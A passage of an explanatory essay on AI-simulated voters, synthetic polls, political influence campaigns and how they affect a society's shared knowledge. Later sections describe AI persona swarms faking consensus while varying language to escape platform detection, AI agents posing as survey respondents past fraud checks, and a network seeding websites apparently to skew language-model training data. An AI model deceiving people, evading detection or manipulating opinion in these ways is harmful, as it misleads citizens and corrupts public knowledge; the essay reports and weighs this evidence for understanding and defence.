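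It is also unclear how much such campaigns achieve. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) combined a survey of about 1,500 American Twitter users with data on the posts they could have seen during the 2016 election. One percent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian influence accounts, and exposure was concentrated among strong Republicans. Users saw many more posts from news organisations and politicians than from the Russian accounts. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure to those accounts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

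Choosing a better division would not have solved the campaign's problem with reach. But the study covered only one platform and could have missed small effects. It also did not measure the impact of the campaign's later notoriety, which may have changed how Americans saw the election or each other.

By contrast, *Digital voter suppression ads tied to lower election turnout* (Petrova, 2026) reports on another study of 2016, which found that people who saw undisclosed digital ads discouraging voting were less likely to vote than those who did not. The ads were heavily aimed at particular demographic groups. This result is harder to interpret than an experiment's, because the advertisers chose whom to target and may have chosen people who were already less likely to vote. Discouraging a group from voting is also different from making it hostile to another group.

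Hostile content spreads well. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) analysed 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by US news organisations and members of Congress. With each additional word that referred to the opposing political side, a post's odds of being shared rose by 67%. For a post with a 20% chance of being shared, one such word would raise that chance to about 29%. But people may share an attack because they already agree with it, so this is evidence about attention more than persuasion.

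Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) provide experimental evidence that such content can change feelings. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, they reordered the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days. Some volunteers saw more content expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic principles, and others saw less. Feelings towards the other party shifted by more than 2 points on a 100-point scale.

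That is a substantial change for ten days, but the researchers achieved it by rearranging whole feeds, which outside campaigns, unlike platforms, usually can't do. Real users had also already written the posts. When a society produces this much hostility without help, an outside campaign's extra posts probably add little, even if a model has chosen them well.

### Do small effects matter?

Sceptics can point to Hewitt and colleagues' observation that many attempts to persuade voters appear to have had minimal effects in practice. Every message competes with news, entertainment and the other side's messages, and the opinions it changes tend to drift back. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants a month after they had talked with GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect on their opinions remained.

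In a close election, though, a campaign doesn't need a large effect. Joe Biden won Georgia by 11,779 votes in 2020, fewer than the 15,197 that testing added in the simulated $5 million campaign. The simulation may overestimate how well survey results carry over to real campaigns, and an opponent who tests ads just as well could cancel much of the gain. Even so, choosing a better message could plausibly decide an election that close.

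Repetition also helps, within limits. Suppose a monthly conversation moves someone by 10 points and 40% of any change survives until the next month. The total change is 14 points after the second conversation and approaches 16.7 after many (10/(1 − 0.4)). Even this assumes that later conversations work as well as the first and that the person keeps agreeing to have them. Repetition may work differently when many accounts express the same view, because people judge an opinion partly by how popular it looks.

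Another reply to the sceptics is that a campaign can learn from its audience as it goes, instead of relying on one forecast. This could correct a model's mistakes, but only if the feedback measures persuasion. David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News that an advertiser can see whether someone bought a product, while reliable information about voters' attitudes and choices is much harder to get. A campaign that relied on how often its posts were shared would probably drift towards attacks on opponents, since those spread well whether or not they change anyone's mind.

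How much a campaign gains from better messages depends on the audience it already has. A 50% improvement could decide a close race for a party that can afford to reach millions of voters, but it would add very little for a network of false accounts with few readers outside a small group of committed partisans. An AI assistant that people already consult about politics would have an audience and be able to converse with it, and Chen and colleagues warn that someone who gained control of such an assistant could use it for mass persuasion.

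## Who builds and uses these models?

Several companies already sell simulated populations. Political campaigns use some of them, and governments have experimented with them or funded related research. Claims about this work often fail to distinguish between having a capability, using it, and changing what people believe or do. For example, a leaked brochure can show that a company offered to sway an election, but not that anyone bought the service, and even a receipt would not show that it changed any voter's mind.

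### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica was the brand name of SCL, a British company that collapsed in 2018 after a scandal over Facebook data. It scored individual voters and grouped similar ones together rather than simulating a population, but it remains the best-documented case of a company selling political influence through data.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), reviewed 700 terabytes of material and more than 300,000 documents. Its final letter to Parliament describes how Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, collected data through a Facebook personality quiz app. About 300,000 people used the app, which also collected data about their friends, up to 87 million people in all by Facebook's estimate. Kogan used the quiz answers and the pages people had "liked" to predict the personalities of users and their friends.

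His company shared data on about 30 million US voters with SCL, which matched it to its own records by name, date of birth and location. SCL then used machine learning to score each voter on partisanship and other traits, and looked for clusters of similar people to target with ads.

SCL advertised "Over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans". The ICO thought this may have been an exaggeration, and its partial list of what SCL held in September 2015 supports that view.

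| Data | People covered | Data points per person |
|---|---|---|
| Voter files | 160 million | About 50 |
| Consumer data from Acxiom and Infogroup | 160 million | About 500 |
| Consumer data from DataTrust | 100 million | 3,000 |
| Facebook likes | 30 million | 570 |
| Personality inventories | 30 million | 10 |

At most 30 million people could have appeared in all five sets, and each would have had about 4,130 data points. SCL may have held other data, but having many data points wouldn't make its predictions accurate. Most of its methods came from free, widely used software. Its models had some success with people in the training data, but the ICO thought the models were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some of SCL's staff doubted the predictions and worried about what the company's leaders were telling the public.

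SCL could build ordinary predictive models, and the ICO understood that its profiling informed Facebook ads aimed at particular groups of US voters. The ICO could not determine whether any specific part of a campaign used Kogan's data. It found that SCL had no part in the Brexit campaign beyond some early work with party membership data. As a privacy regulator, the ICO did not set out to measure whether the ads changed votes, and its letter contains no evidence that they did.

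The evidence is incomplete, so it does not clear the company. Some seized devices were encrypted or damaged, and several senior figures refused interviews. Writing in Byline Times (2020), a former member of the parliamentary committee called the letter narrow because it mainly answered the committee's questions, and noted that it did not cover a Channel 4 News report on the Trump campaign's attempts to deter African-American voters.

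The company claimed more than the evidence supported, partly because its clients could not easily check its claims. A client could see that it had won, but not how many votes it would have received without the ads. Simulmatics had benefited from the same uncertainty after Kennedy's victory.

### GoLaxy

In April 2025, a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, an adviser at Vanderbilt University, a link to PDFs in Mandarin, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. They came from GoLaxy, a company in Beijing. Goldstein and the political scientist Brett Benson later released them through the university as an archive, *The GoLaxy Documents*.

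GoLaxy's public and private descriptions of itself differ. According to a New York Times report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the company advertises itself as a firm that gathers data and analyses public sentiment for Chinese companies and the government. In the documents, it claims that it can reshape public opinion on the government's behalf, and it describes a "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, that can target individual social media users. According to the archive's summary, the firm harvests data, builds detailed profiles and uses AI to spread propaganda. If this is accurate, GoLaxy both analysed audiences and produced messages for them.

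A research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy in 2010. Defense One (2025) reports that the documents indicate work with senior intelligence, party and military bodies, but with no public confirmation of direct government control. The Vanderbilt researchers said that GoLaxy had run influence campaigns against Hong Kong and Taiwan. In a statement to the *Times*, the company denied building a bot network or psychological profiling tools, or doing any election work.

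The researchers described the evidence more cautiously in 2026 than in 2025. Their 2025 essay, reprinted in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), stated that GoLaxy was already carrying out such operations. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) says that the firm "claims to have worked for" Chinese intelligence and the military. The later wording is safer because a company looking for customers has reason to exaggerate its connections.

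The documents are good evidence that GoLaxy wanted to build and sell such a system. They are weaker evidence that the system worked as described or that GoLaxy used it against Hong Kong and Taiwan, and no public evidence shows that it changed anyone's opinion. To prove that GoLaxy used it, investigators would need to link particular accounts or posts to the company. Proving that it changed opinions would be harder, because there is no randomly assigned group of people in Taiwan who were kept from seeing the posts and could serve as a comparison.

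### DARPA's INCAS programme

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has also funded work on how populations respond to propaganda. The stated purpose of the programme, Influence Campaign Awareness and Sensemaking (INCAS), was to defend against online foreign influence campaigns by helping US analysts detect and track them.

Analysts had been doing this largely by hand, searching for keywords and reading hundreds or thousands of documents. To learn who was responding to a campaign, they borrowed digital marketing tools that divide an audience by age, interests and personality. DARPA's *INCAS* programme page says that these tools could not explain or predict reactions to geopolitical messages well, and that fixed demographic groups were too crude. A rumour that foreign soldiers had damaged a shrine, for example, might anger devout people of every age and leave their less religious neighbours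 unmoved, so a breakdown by age would show almost no difference between groups.

INCAS therefore planned to start with the people who were responding and work out what they had in common. C4ISRNET's *Pentagon research office wants innovative tools to spot influence campaigns* (2020) lists "worldviews, morals and sacred values" among the attributes the programme would look for. Another part of the programme would link messages to reactions over time and across platforms. In 2021 DARPA selected research teams led by five organisations, including the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute and the software company Uncharted.

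This is easier than predicting a trigger because the analyst can already see the message and some of the response. But reliably knowing which values make people respond to which messages would also help someone design the next campaign.

According to its 2020 briefing slides, DARPA planned to keep the research unclassified and to consult operational users throughout, so that they could eventually take over the tools. The programme is now complete, but its web page gives no results. The public record therefore shows that DARPA paid for the research, but not how well the tools predicted a population's response, whether any agency uses them, or whether they have helped anyone stop a campaign.

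### The companies

The commercial market is easier to see. Aaru, the New York company that wrongly predicted a Harris victory in 2024, is now worth more than a billion dollars. Simile grew out of research by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who created the 25-agent town and the interview-based agents described earlier. Simile's *The Simulation Company* calls the company's product "the first AI simulation of society" and says leading companies use it to rehearse earnings calls, model lawsuit outcomes and test policy changes. Bain Capital Ventures' *The Human Layer of AI* announces that Simile has raised more than $200 million at a $2 billion valuation, and names politics among the fields it could transform.

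Simile also says it is developing a model to predict human behaviour in any situation and at any scale. This goes far beyond the published evidence. The funding shows that investors expect demand for such predictions, but that demand could exist even if the predictions are poor. Simile reports that it has a product and commercial customers, but the product's benefit to those customers is unproven and its use in politics is still mainly an ambition.

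Older polling firms have also entered the field. YouGov bought Yabble, a New Zealand company that sells synthetic responses, in 2024, and Savanta offers its clients virtual people to question. Key (2026) interviewed several founders in the field for *It's kind of like magic*, and they mostly cite speed, cost and secrecy as the advantages. A finance minister, for example, could test a tax on simulated voters instead of leaking it to the newspapers and appearing to retreat when people object. Joseph Wright of Semilattice, a start-up that simulates complex systems, hopes people will come to trust simulations as they trust weather forecasts, by repeatedly seeing them come true.

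Weather forecasters earned trust by publishing daily forecasts that anyone could check against the weather, but a private simulation run for a campaign leaves no public record of its accuracy.

Princeton researcher Manoel Horta Ribeiro makes a more modest case for combining synthetic respondents with real ones to increase a survey's statistical power. He told Key that "it's kind of like magic". The method is sound when researchers use the real answers to correct the synthetic ones, but the gain was small in the Swedish vaccination trial.

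The critics include Weatherby and Recht, who warn in an essay quoted in Futurism's *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?* that "pure fictions" may soon pass for scientific and political knowledge. Something like this had already happened on a small scale in March 2026, when the news site Axios reported that most people trusted their doctors and nurses. Axios did not initially disclose that the figure came from an Aaru simulation.

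In *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), a piece for a campaign trade magazine, Allen Porter worries most about answers that sound plausible. A campaign manager who asks a model what undecided voters think on the morning after a debate will get a convincing reply, whether or not it is right. Porter cites the study by Bisbee and colleagues, in which 48% of the relationships between variables differed significantly from those in human data. Nearly a third of these, or about 15% of all the relationships tested, ran in the opposite direction. The study used an early version of ChatGPT, so newer models may do better, but a campaign manager still couldn't tell from the answer alone which relationships were wrong.

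Some people in the industry share these doubts. Fintan Smith, who co-founded the polling start-up Convergent Opinion, told Key that synthetic respondents could suit routine market research but might miss anything new, such as an election in which the party leaders put on chicken costumes and ran around Westminster hitting people. James He, whose company Artificial Societies sells simulated audiences, has reservations about using them for political campaigns and thinks politicians should still talk to real people.

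### Synthetic voters in the 2026 midterms

Republican campaigns were using these products by spring 2026. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that their strategists used Aaru to simulate an area's voters, ask them about candidates and issues, and predict their reactions to ads. They also used MiroFish, a platform that forecasts public opinion with simulated people. An operative could load polls and news stories into it and ask how an event, such as the end of the Iran war, might affect voters' behavior.

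Users praised Aaru's speed and low cost, and said it reproduced an area's electorate well. These were impressions from people who had chosen the tool, and none of them gave a measured error. Axios also quotes a strategist who called another program, EyesOver, "crazy accurate", but EyesOver scans real social media posts rather than simulating voters.

Democrats were slower to adopt AI. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, 64% of Republican consultants used it daily for work, compared with 49% of Democratic ones. Those figures cover AI of any kind, so they don't show how many consultants used synthetic voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes a different use, AI text messaging, which can ask real voters for their views and sometimes tries to persuade them.

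Journalists and users have therefore established that campaigns used synthetic voters, but not how many did or how much they relied on the results. In August, Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who has studied campaign technology since 1996, still expected only a few important Senate campaigns to experiment with simulated focus groups. She told Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, that she expected simulated focus groups to be the next cutting-edge technology in the 2028 presidential race.

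Synthetic forecasts of the Senate races were somewhat less accurate than polls, but that is weak evidence about how well campaigns' private simulations worked for choosing ads. The election result is also weak evidence, since nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the tools.

An experiment on actual votes would have to be impossibly large. For an evenly split vote, the usual formula is

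people needed per group ≈ 2 × 0.25 × 7.85 / d²

where d is the difference to detect, as a proportion, and 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. In the earlier estimate for 2020 races below the presidential level, choosing a better ad gained 0.6 percentage points in a survey but only about 0.006 in the field. With d at 0.00006, each group would need about 1.1 billion people. Even if information about party and past votes cut that by 90%, the experiment would need more than 100 million people in each group.

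A vendor could more easily test its product in a survey, by comparing ads its model chose with ads campaign staff chose. Detecting a 0.6-point difference would take about 109,000 people per group, or about 11,000 with the same 90% reduction. That is expensive but feasible for a billion-dollar company. The survey would show whether the model chose more persuasive ads, but not whether those ads won votes.

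Even a successful tool might give neither party a lasting advantage if both can buy it. The poll analyst Nate Silver, quoted by Key, would instead spend more on finding a representative sample of real voters, because his opponents would not have that data.

British politicians have shown interest too. *The Spectator* reported in 2025 that Morgan McSweeney, then chief of staff in Downing Street, was experimenting with synthetic voters, but there is no sign that the results affected a decision. The research company Prime Radiant told Key that it was developing tools to suggest topics to canvassers, street by street, in a mayoral election. Aaru says its technology is "used to select candidates for office". That would be a much more consequential use, but Aaru names no candidate or party, so nobody can check the claim.

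### When should a party use simulated voters?

*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) offers political parties rules for using simulated focus groups. In an ordinary focus group, six to ten people discuss a subject while a researcher observes. According to the paper, only real people can show a party how voters make sense of an issue together, including how they argue, fall silent or change their minds. Language models tend to agree too easily, drift out of character and suppress minority views, so a simulated discussion can reach a consensus that no real group would.

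They think simulation is better for comparing messages or testing how a message might hold up after an attack. The evidence a party needs depends on how much damage a wrong answer could do.

| How the party will use the result | Recommended evidence |
|---|---|
| To generate ideas internally | Invented personas, or personas based on data about voters |
| To make limited, reversible decisions, such as scheduling | Simulations based on voter data, preferably corrected by real people |
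| To choose paid ads or target voters | Simulations corrected by real people to decide what to test, then live focus groups or experiments before launch |

In their imagined example, a party has three messages for swing voters. Simulated voters prefer Message A and show little interest in Message C. Real focus groups respond more strongly to Message B and question Message A's credibility for reasons the simulation missed. The party chooses Message B, uses another simulation to look for weaknesses an opponent might attack, and checks the revised version with real people.

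The rules are sensible, but nobody has tested whether parties that follow them make better decisions. They are also unclear about intermediate risks. The general guidance allows simulations based on voter data for reversible decisions, but the example treats such simulations as insufficient and moves to live groups.

A bigger problem is assuming that more data about real people makes a simulation more trustworthy. Extra data barely improved the accuracy of Peng and colleagues' digital twins, and in the vaccination trials it made the simulations more realistic but did not make their predictions of effects reliable. A party should check whether its simulation has predicted the effects of similar messages, however much data went into it.

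Simulations could also change how a party works. Novelli and colleagues warn of "results shopping", in which a faction runs simulations until one supports its position. Cost and delay limit how often a faction can do this with human focus groups. If each simulation independently had a 20% chance of favouring a weak proposal, a faction that ran ten would have an 89% chance of getting at least one favourable result (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

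The same speed could make staff worse at interpreting real voters. A simulation takes hours while live focus groups take weeks, so staff under pressure will choose the simulation. After several elections, fewer of them will know how to tell polite agreement from enthusiasm. This prediction is plausible because other kinds of automation have eroded skills that people stopped practising, but parties have not used simulated groups long enough to test it. Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that simulation might still be an improvement for a party that could never afford focus groups.

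They would ban three uses, however accurate the simulation: modelling another party's voters to design attacks, calibrating messages to discourage targeted groups from voting, and refining disinformation. A party could do all three with the tools it would use to understand its own supporters, and a hostile state could use the same tools. The first ban would be particularly hard to apply because a party that tests its messages on swing voters will inevitably simulate some of its opponents' supporters.

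### Would anyone notice?

Outsiders can see a campaign's public posts but not its simulated focus groups. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta publish threat reports about misuse they have detected, which could in principle reveal an operation that used AI to study its audience as well as to write for it. A company that hosts a model can examine the requests sent to it, but a propagandist's request to compare messages can look innocent. If the propagandist buys simulations from another company, the model's developer may see only that company's account. If the propagandist runs an open-weight model on their own computers, the developer can't see the requests.

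Influence campaigns become visible when they publish something, after they have already chosen their audience and message elsewhere. The threat reports can therefore cover only some of the cases, and if a report doesn't mention audience analysis, that is weak evidence that nobody was doing it.

Ordinary campaigns can be secretive too. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) says that Donald Trump's 2016 campaign publicly dismissed data-driven strategy while working with Cambridge Analytica. It also suggests that the most important uses of AI in the 2026 midterms may not become known until 2027 or later. Investigators learned what they know about Cambridge Analytica from former employees and seized computers, and about GoLaxy from a link to a set of its files.

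## What happens to a society's shared knowledge?

An influence campaign can damage what a society knows about itself even if it persuades no one. Societies use polls, petitions, elections and conversation to find out what their members think, and these all work better when people reach their opinions at least partly on their own.

### Why groups can know more than their members

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how often a majority vote would be right. His jury theorem assumes that a question has a correct answer, that every voter has the same chance p of choosing it, and that voters make their mistakes independently. With an odd number of voters n, the majority is right with probability

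P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where the sum runs over every k greater than n/2, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n.

Suppose each voter is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. Out of three voters, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. That rises to about 75% with 11 voters and 98% with 101. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right about 2% of the time, so adding voters makes a misinformed group less likely to be right.

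Averaging people's estimates also cancels out independent mistakes. If everyone's errors have the same variance, and the average correlation between two people's errors is r, then

variance of the average = variance of one person's error × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With independent errors, r is 0 and the variance shrinks to 1/n of its original size. Comparing the two cases gives the number of independent people who would do as well as the correlated group:

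effective number of independent voices = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 1,000 voices with a correlation of 0.05, the effective number of independent voices is 1,000/50.95, or about 20. A million voices with the same correlation also count as only about 20, because the effective number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation. A jury of a thousand independent voters who are each right 60% of the time would almost never choose the wrong answer, but with a correlation of 0.05 it would do so nearly one time in five.

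Real people never form their opinions fully independently. They read the same newspapers and talk to each other, and copying a better-informed neighbour can improve the group's answer. The danger is treating opinions that share a source as separate evidence. Verasight's synthetic polls had this problem, since 5,000 respondents simulated by one model were barely more accurate than 500.

### Synthetic consensus

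Synthetic consensus occurs when coordinated artificial accounts make it look as if many independent people agree. Schroeder and colleagues, writing in *Science* in January 2026, argue that "swarms" of AI personas could create it far more convincingly than older bot networks. They define a malicious swarm as one whose accounts keep stable identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in varied language, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision, and can work across platforms.

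Older networks of fake accounts tend to repeat a script, so platforms look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. The accounts in an AI swarm could push the same view while differing in vocabulary, posting times and apparent politics.

Suppose 60 residents comment on a housing plan, 24 for it and 36 against, and one operator adds 40 artificial accounts that support it. A reader sees 64 comments in favour and 36 against, even though most of the residents oppose the plan. The 100 comments represent at most 61 independent opinions, those of the 60 residents and the operator. Some residents may change their minds or stop commenting because they think they are outnumbered. Deleting the fake accounts later would correct the count but would not restore the opinions those residents would have formed on their own.

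Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to run millions of small A/B tests, in which different people see different versions of a message and the sender keeps the more successful one. An operator would probably run out of viewers before computing power. A test needs about 3,800 viewers per version to distinguish a post that 3% of viewers share from one that 2% share, so a million such tests would take more than 7 billion views. Detecting larger differences takes fewer viewers, but the tests would still measure sharing, which is a poor guide to persuasion.

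Much of the article is a forecast. It documents that language models can cheaply write falsehoods that readers rate as more human-like than those written by people, and that conversations with models have shifted firmly held beliefs in the laboratory. It also cites deepfakes in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. It documents no swarm with all five properties and no case in which synthetic consensus changed a population's opinion. It describes its proposed routes to harm as conditional. In a companion essay, *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst likewise write that they "foresee" swarms. The 2025 preprint said that swarms might create the illusion of a majority "within days", but the published version gives no timescale, which suits the evidence better.

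The evidence for the psychology is better. In the *Leading the Herd Astray* experiment, researchers reversed the displayed popularity of songs, and for most songs the false popularity became real over time. A newer experiment, *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), put AI agents into groups of people developing shared conventions. The agents were not mediators, but they changed how strongly the groups agreed, what they agreed on, and how much people felt the result was their own.

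In the study, adding more agents did not always increase agreement. A low proportion of agents helped groups agree sooner without changing what they agreed on, because the agents adapted to the language people were already using. The effects of other proportions were hard to predict from conversations between one person and one agent.

These experiments make synthetic consensus plausible, but neither tested it on political beliefs. People usually want to settle on a shared convention, and they lose nothing by liking a song, but many would resist a majority that contradicted their politics.

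### Politicians and invented publics

A simulated public can affect a society without persuading any voters if people in power act on it. Jennifer Stromer-Galley told Karpas that she worries about leaders using AI to learn what the public thinks and then reflecting the result back to the public. Politicians help decide which issues people discuss, so a concern that exists only in the simulation could become a subject of public debate, while concerns the simulation missed could get less attention.

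The errors would be systematic. In Verasight's tests, a synthetic sample was off by 30 points on people's experiences of inadequate medical care but came close on Trump's approval rating. A government that relied on such a sample would misjudge hardship even while it measured its own popularity fairly accurately. Courtney Kennedy, then Pew Research Center's vice president of methods and innovation, said in the center's *Q&A* (2026) that leaders learn from polls about the hardships people face.

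There is no public evidence that a politician has made a different decision because of simulated voters. But events in August 2026 showed how easily made-up public opinion can enter a campaign. According to ABC News' *Fake polling from mysterious company highlights danger of unvetted election surveys* (2026), an unknown firm called Median Strategies published at least three election polls that it later admitted were fabricated. One put Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass about 12 points ahead of her rival. Her campaign shared it as evidence that she was gaining momentum, and the *California Post* covered it.

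There is no indication that the firm used AI, and it hardly needed AI to type numbers into a table. AI would help more with producing supporting details, such as thousands of plausible individual survey responses. The major polling aggregators rejected the Median polls because basic information about them was missing. Mary Radcliffe of the aggregator FiftyPlusOne acknowledged that the firm might have passed her checks if it had answered her questions plausibly.

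Some pollsters openly combine people's answers with AI-generated ones. *AI polls are fake polls* reports that in March 2026 the Public Sentiment Institute added 114 AI agents to a sample of 373 people. If the people in such a sample were evenly split on a policy and 70% of the agents supported it, the combined poll would show 55% support, even though there was no majority among the people interviewed.

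### Who is answering the survey?

In 2025 many British newspapers reported a Christian revival among the young. The story came from a YouGov survey for the Bible Society, which put monthly church attendance in England and Wales at 12% of adults in 2024, according to The Independent's *Poll claiming increase in UK church attendance scrapped due to major flaw* (2026). About a year after the survey report came out, YouGov found fraudulent respondents in the data and admitted it had not switched on important quality controls. The Bible Society then withdrew the report.

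A survey that chose people at random had shown no revival. NatCen's *No revival in sight* reports that weekly attendance at Christian services in Britain fell from 8% of adults in 2018 to 5% in 2024, and was still 5% in 2025. Nobody has shown that the fraudulent respondents used AI, but the case shows how a contaminated survey can mislead a country about itself and how a better survey can expose the error.

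The YouGov survey was an opt-in poll, which people sign up to take, often for small rewards. Such polls attract bogus respondents, who answer as quickly as possible without trying to be truthful, and many of them say yes to almost anything. They distort estimates of rare behaviour the most. If 2% of the public does something and 5% of a sample consists of bogus respondents who always say yes, the survey's estimate will be 6.9%, more than three times the true figure. On a question that divides the public evenly, the same respondents would raise the result by only 2.5 points.

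Mercer (2026) studied this problem for Pew in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*. The survey covered 11,114 Americans in November 2024, just after the presidential election, and included four trap questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social network that Pew had made up. Eighteen percent answered yes to at least one of the four questions.

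Pew compared the trap questions with two other ways of removing bogus respondents: a commercial screening service and a search for each person in a voter database. Donald Trump had beaten Kamala Harris by about 2 points.

| Screening method | Respondents removed | Harris's lead in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 points |
| Trap questions | 18% | 3 points |
| Commercial screening | 48% | 6 points |
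| Matching to voter records | 64% | 7 points |

Matching to voter records removed mostly genuine people, many of whom had declined to give their names. The other two methods improved most measures of data quality but made the election estimate worse, because the genuine respondents leaned too far towards Harris, while bogus respondents tended to claim they had voted for the winner. In earlier surveys about the 2020 election, the corresponding group had favoured Joe Biden by 34 to 51 points. The unscreened survey was close to the right result because these two errors cancelled out, so a good election estimate doesn't show that a survey's other results are sound.

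Only about 1% of the written answers looked AI-written, though Mercer notes that subtler AI answers may have gone undetected. The survey is also two years old, and AI agents have improved greatly since then.

The political scientist Sean Westwood argues that the problem could become much worse. According to the abstract in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), he built an AI agent that completed surveys by itself and concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a human. Pollsters can tell something is wrong when a survey finds that a tenth of Americans have been to space. They would get no such warning from plausible AI answers, which could also make the public seem more united than it is, because synthetic respondents tend to agree with each other too much.

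Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing a survey does not show that an agent could survive in a well-run panel. Such panels track each member's identity, device and behaviour over many surveys, so an agent would need a believable history as well as believable answers. Rothschild and colleagues also criticise Westwood for withholding his code, which prevents others from checking the result, although publishing it could help fraudsters.

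A study by the survey company Prolific supports the critics. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth, Amazon Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers probably came from old-fashioned scripted bots, because they were poor, while the chatbots the researchers tested did better than humans on nearly every measure.

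Prolific sells survey respondents, and one of its employees co-wrote the reply to Westwood, so it has an interest in the answer. Its tool, which outsiders can't test, caught all 125 surveys that known AI agents completed. That result is impressive, but it is weak evidence that the tool would catch an agent designed to avoid it.

For now, paid humans seem to be a larger source of bad data than AI, but AI could make fraud much more profitable. Kennedy imagines someone with five automated accounts, each completing 200 surveys a day at $1 per survey, which would earn $30,000 a month. On Pew's panel, which invites randomly chosen households by post and gives each member one account, a cheat would earn about $22. Random-sample surveys are therefore well protected against fraud, but they cost more, and a society that stops paying for them loses its way of noticing when cheaper surveys are wrong.

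### When nobody believes the crowd

Fake agreement can also do harm after people learn it is fake. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some propagandists may want investigators to expose their swarms, because the discovery would make people doubt genuine opinion too. Platforms and users could mistake real people for bots, and a politician who dislikes a protest could dismiss it as artificial.

In Granovetter's crowd of 100, thresholds run from 0 to 99, so one person's action eventually brings in everyone. Suppose they organise online, and everyone assumes that half the participants they see are fake. The person with a threshold of 1 now needs to see two participants but sees only one, so the protest stops at one person, even if no swarm exists. Real crowds are less easily stopped, as Macy and Evtushenko showed, but widespread suspicion would still make it harder for people with a shared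 grievance to find each other.

This harm is a forecast, and doubt has some benefits. Schroeder and colleagues point out that people might turn to accountable news organisations or to smaller groups with clearer rules, although private groups expose people to fewer opposing views. Platforms also have a reason to intervene, since they lose money when users leave.

Research on news suggests that excessive doubt is already a problem. *Don't Panic Yet*, an essay on AI and elections written after the 2024 votes, cites an analysis of more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries. They were good at telling true news from false, but they erred more often by doubting true stories than by believing false ones. The analysis doesn't show how people judge whether a crowd is sincere. If they have the same tendency there, warnings about swarms could cause some of the same harm as the swarms by making people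 distrust sincere crowds.

### Models that learn from their own mistakes

Publishing a poll can change the opinions it measures. Suppose 40% of people support a policy, a model's synthetic poll reports 50%, and publication moves real support a tenth of the way towards the reported figure, to 41%. A real survey taken afterwards would show an error of 9 points instead of 10, so publishing the mistake would have made the model look more accurate. If the model keeps overestimating support by 10 points, and a new poll has the same effect each month, support will reach 45% after five months.

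Nobody has measured this effect for synthetic polls. It could be close to zero, or even reversed if people rally to the side that seems to be losing. An ordinary poll can also influence opinion, but the next one surveys real people again, so it may correct the last one's error.

Errors can also pass from one model to the next. Suppose each new model adds an error of d points of its own, and a share s of what it learns about public opinion comes from the previous model's output. Then

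new error = d + s × previous error

If d is 2 points and s is 0.5, the error grows from 2 points to 3, then 3.5, and approaches 4. If s is 0.8, it approaches 10 points. If models learn only from earlier models, it grows without limit. Real surveys keep the error down if developers can distinguish them from synthetic ones.

False information could skew a simulation even if the model isn't retrained on it. When Verasight gave its synthetic respondents a news briefing, their answers relied too heavily on the national figures in it. A false poll in that briefing would presumably have had the same influence, and the next simulation would then have seemed to confirm it.

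Some organisations try to keep the two kinds of data separate. 50+1 (2026), the aggregator that rejected the Median polls, also refuses to collect synthetic polls. But language models can be trained on news articles as well as carefully maintained databases, and the Axios story about trust in doctors initially gave no sign that its figures were simulated.

Propagandists may already be trying to exploit this. Schroeder and colleagues describe a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that are hard to use and attract few human readers. They infer that it mainly targets software that collects text for training language models. The websites' design makes this inference reasonable, but it doesn't show how much the network changed any model's answers.

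### The sceptics

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about AI and misinformation are overblown. The internet already contains far more misinformation than anyone reads, and AI does not give people more attention or make them want more false stories, so making misinformation easier to produce won't necessarily increase how much people consume. Most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets, while a small group of strong partisans and people who distrust institutions seek out most of the misinformation.

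They also point out that AI can make reliable news more appealing. If 98 of every 100 articles people read are reliable, then reading 1% more reliable articles would add as many articles as reading 49% more misleading ones. They estimate that misinformation would gain overall only if AI increased its appeal 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable news.

The 2024 elections fitted this view. *Don't Panic Yet* argues that AI mattered much less than familiar influences, including politicians willing to lie. The essay also argues that repeating a claim endlessly won't necessarily make people believe it. In experiments, people tend to believe claims they have heard before, but the effect disappears when they distrust the source or think the information around them is poor. If so, it would be hard to manufacture agreement on a platform full of obvious bots.

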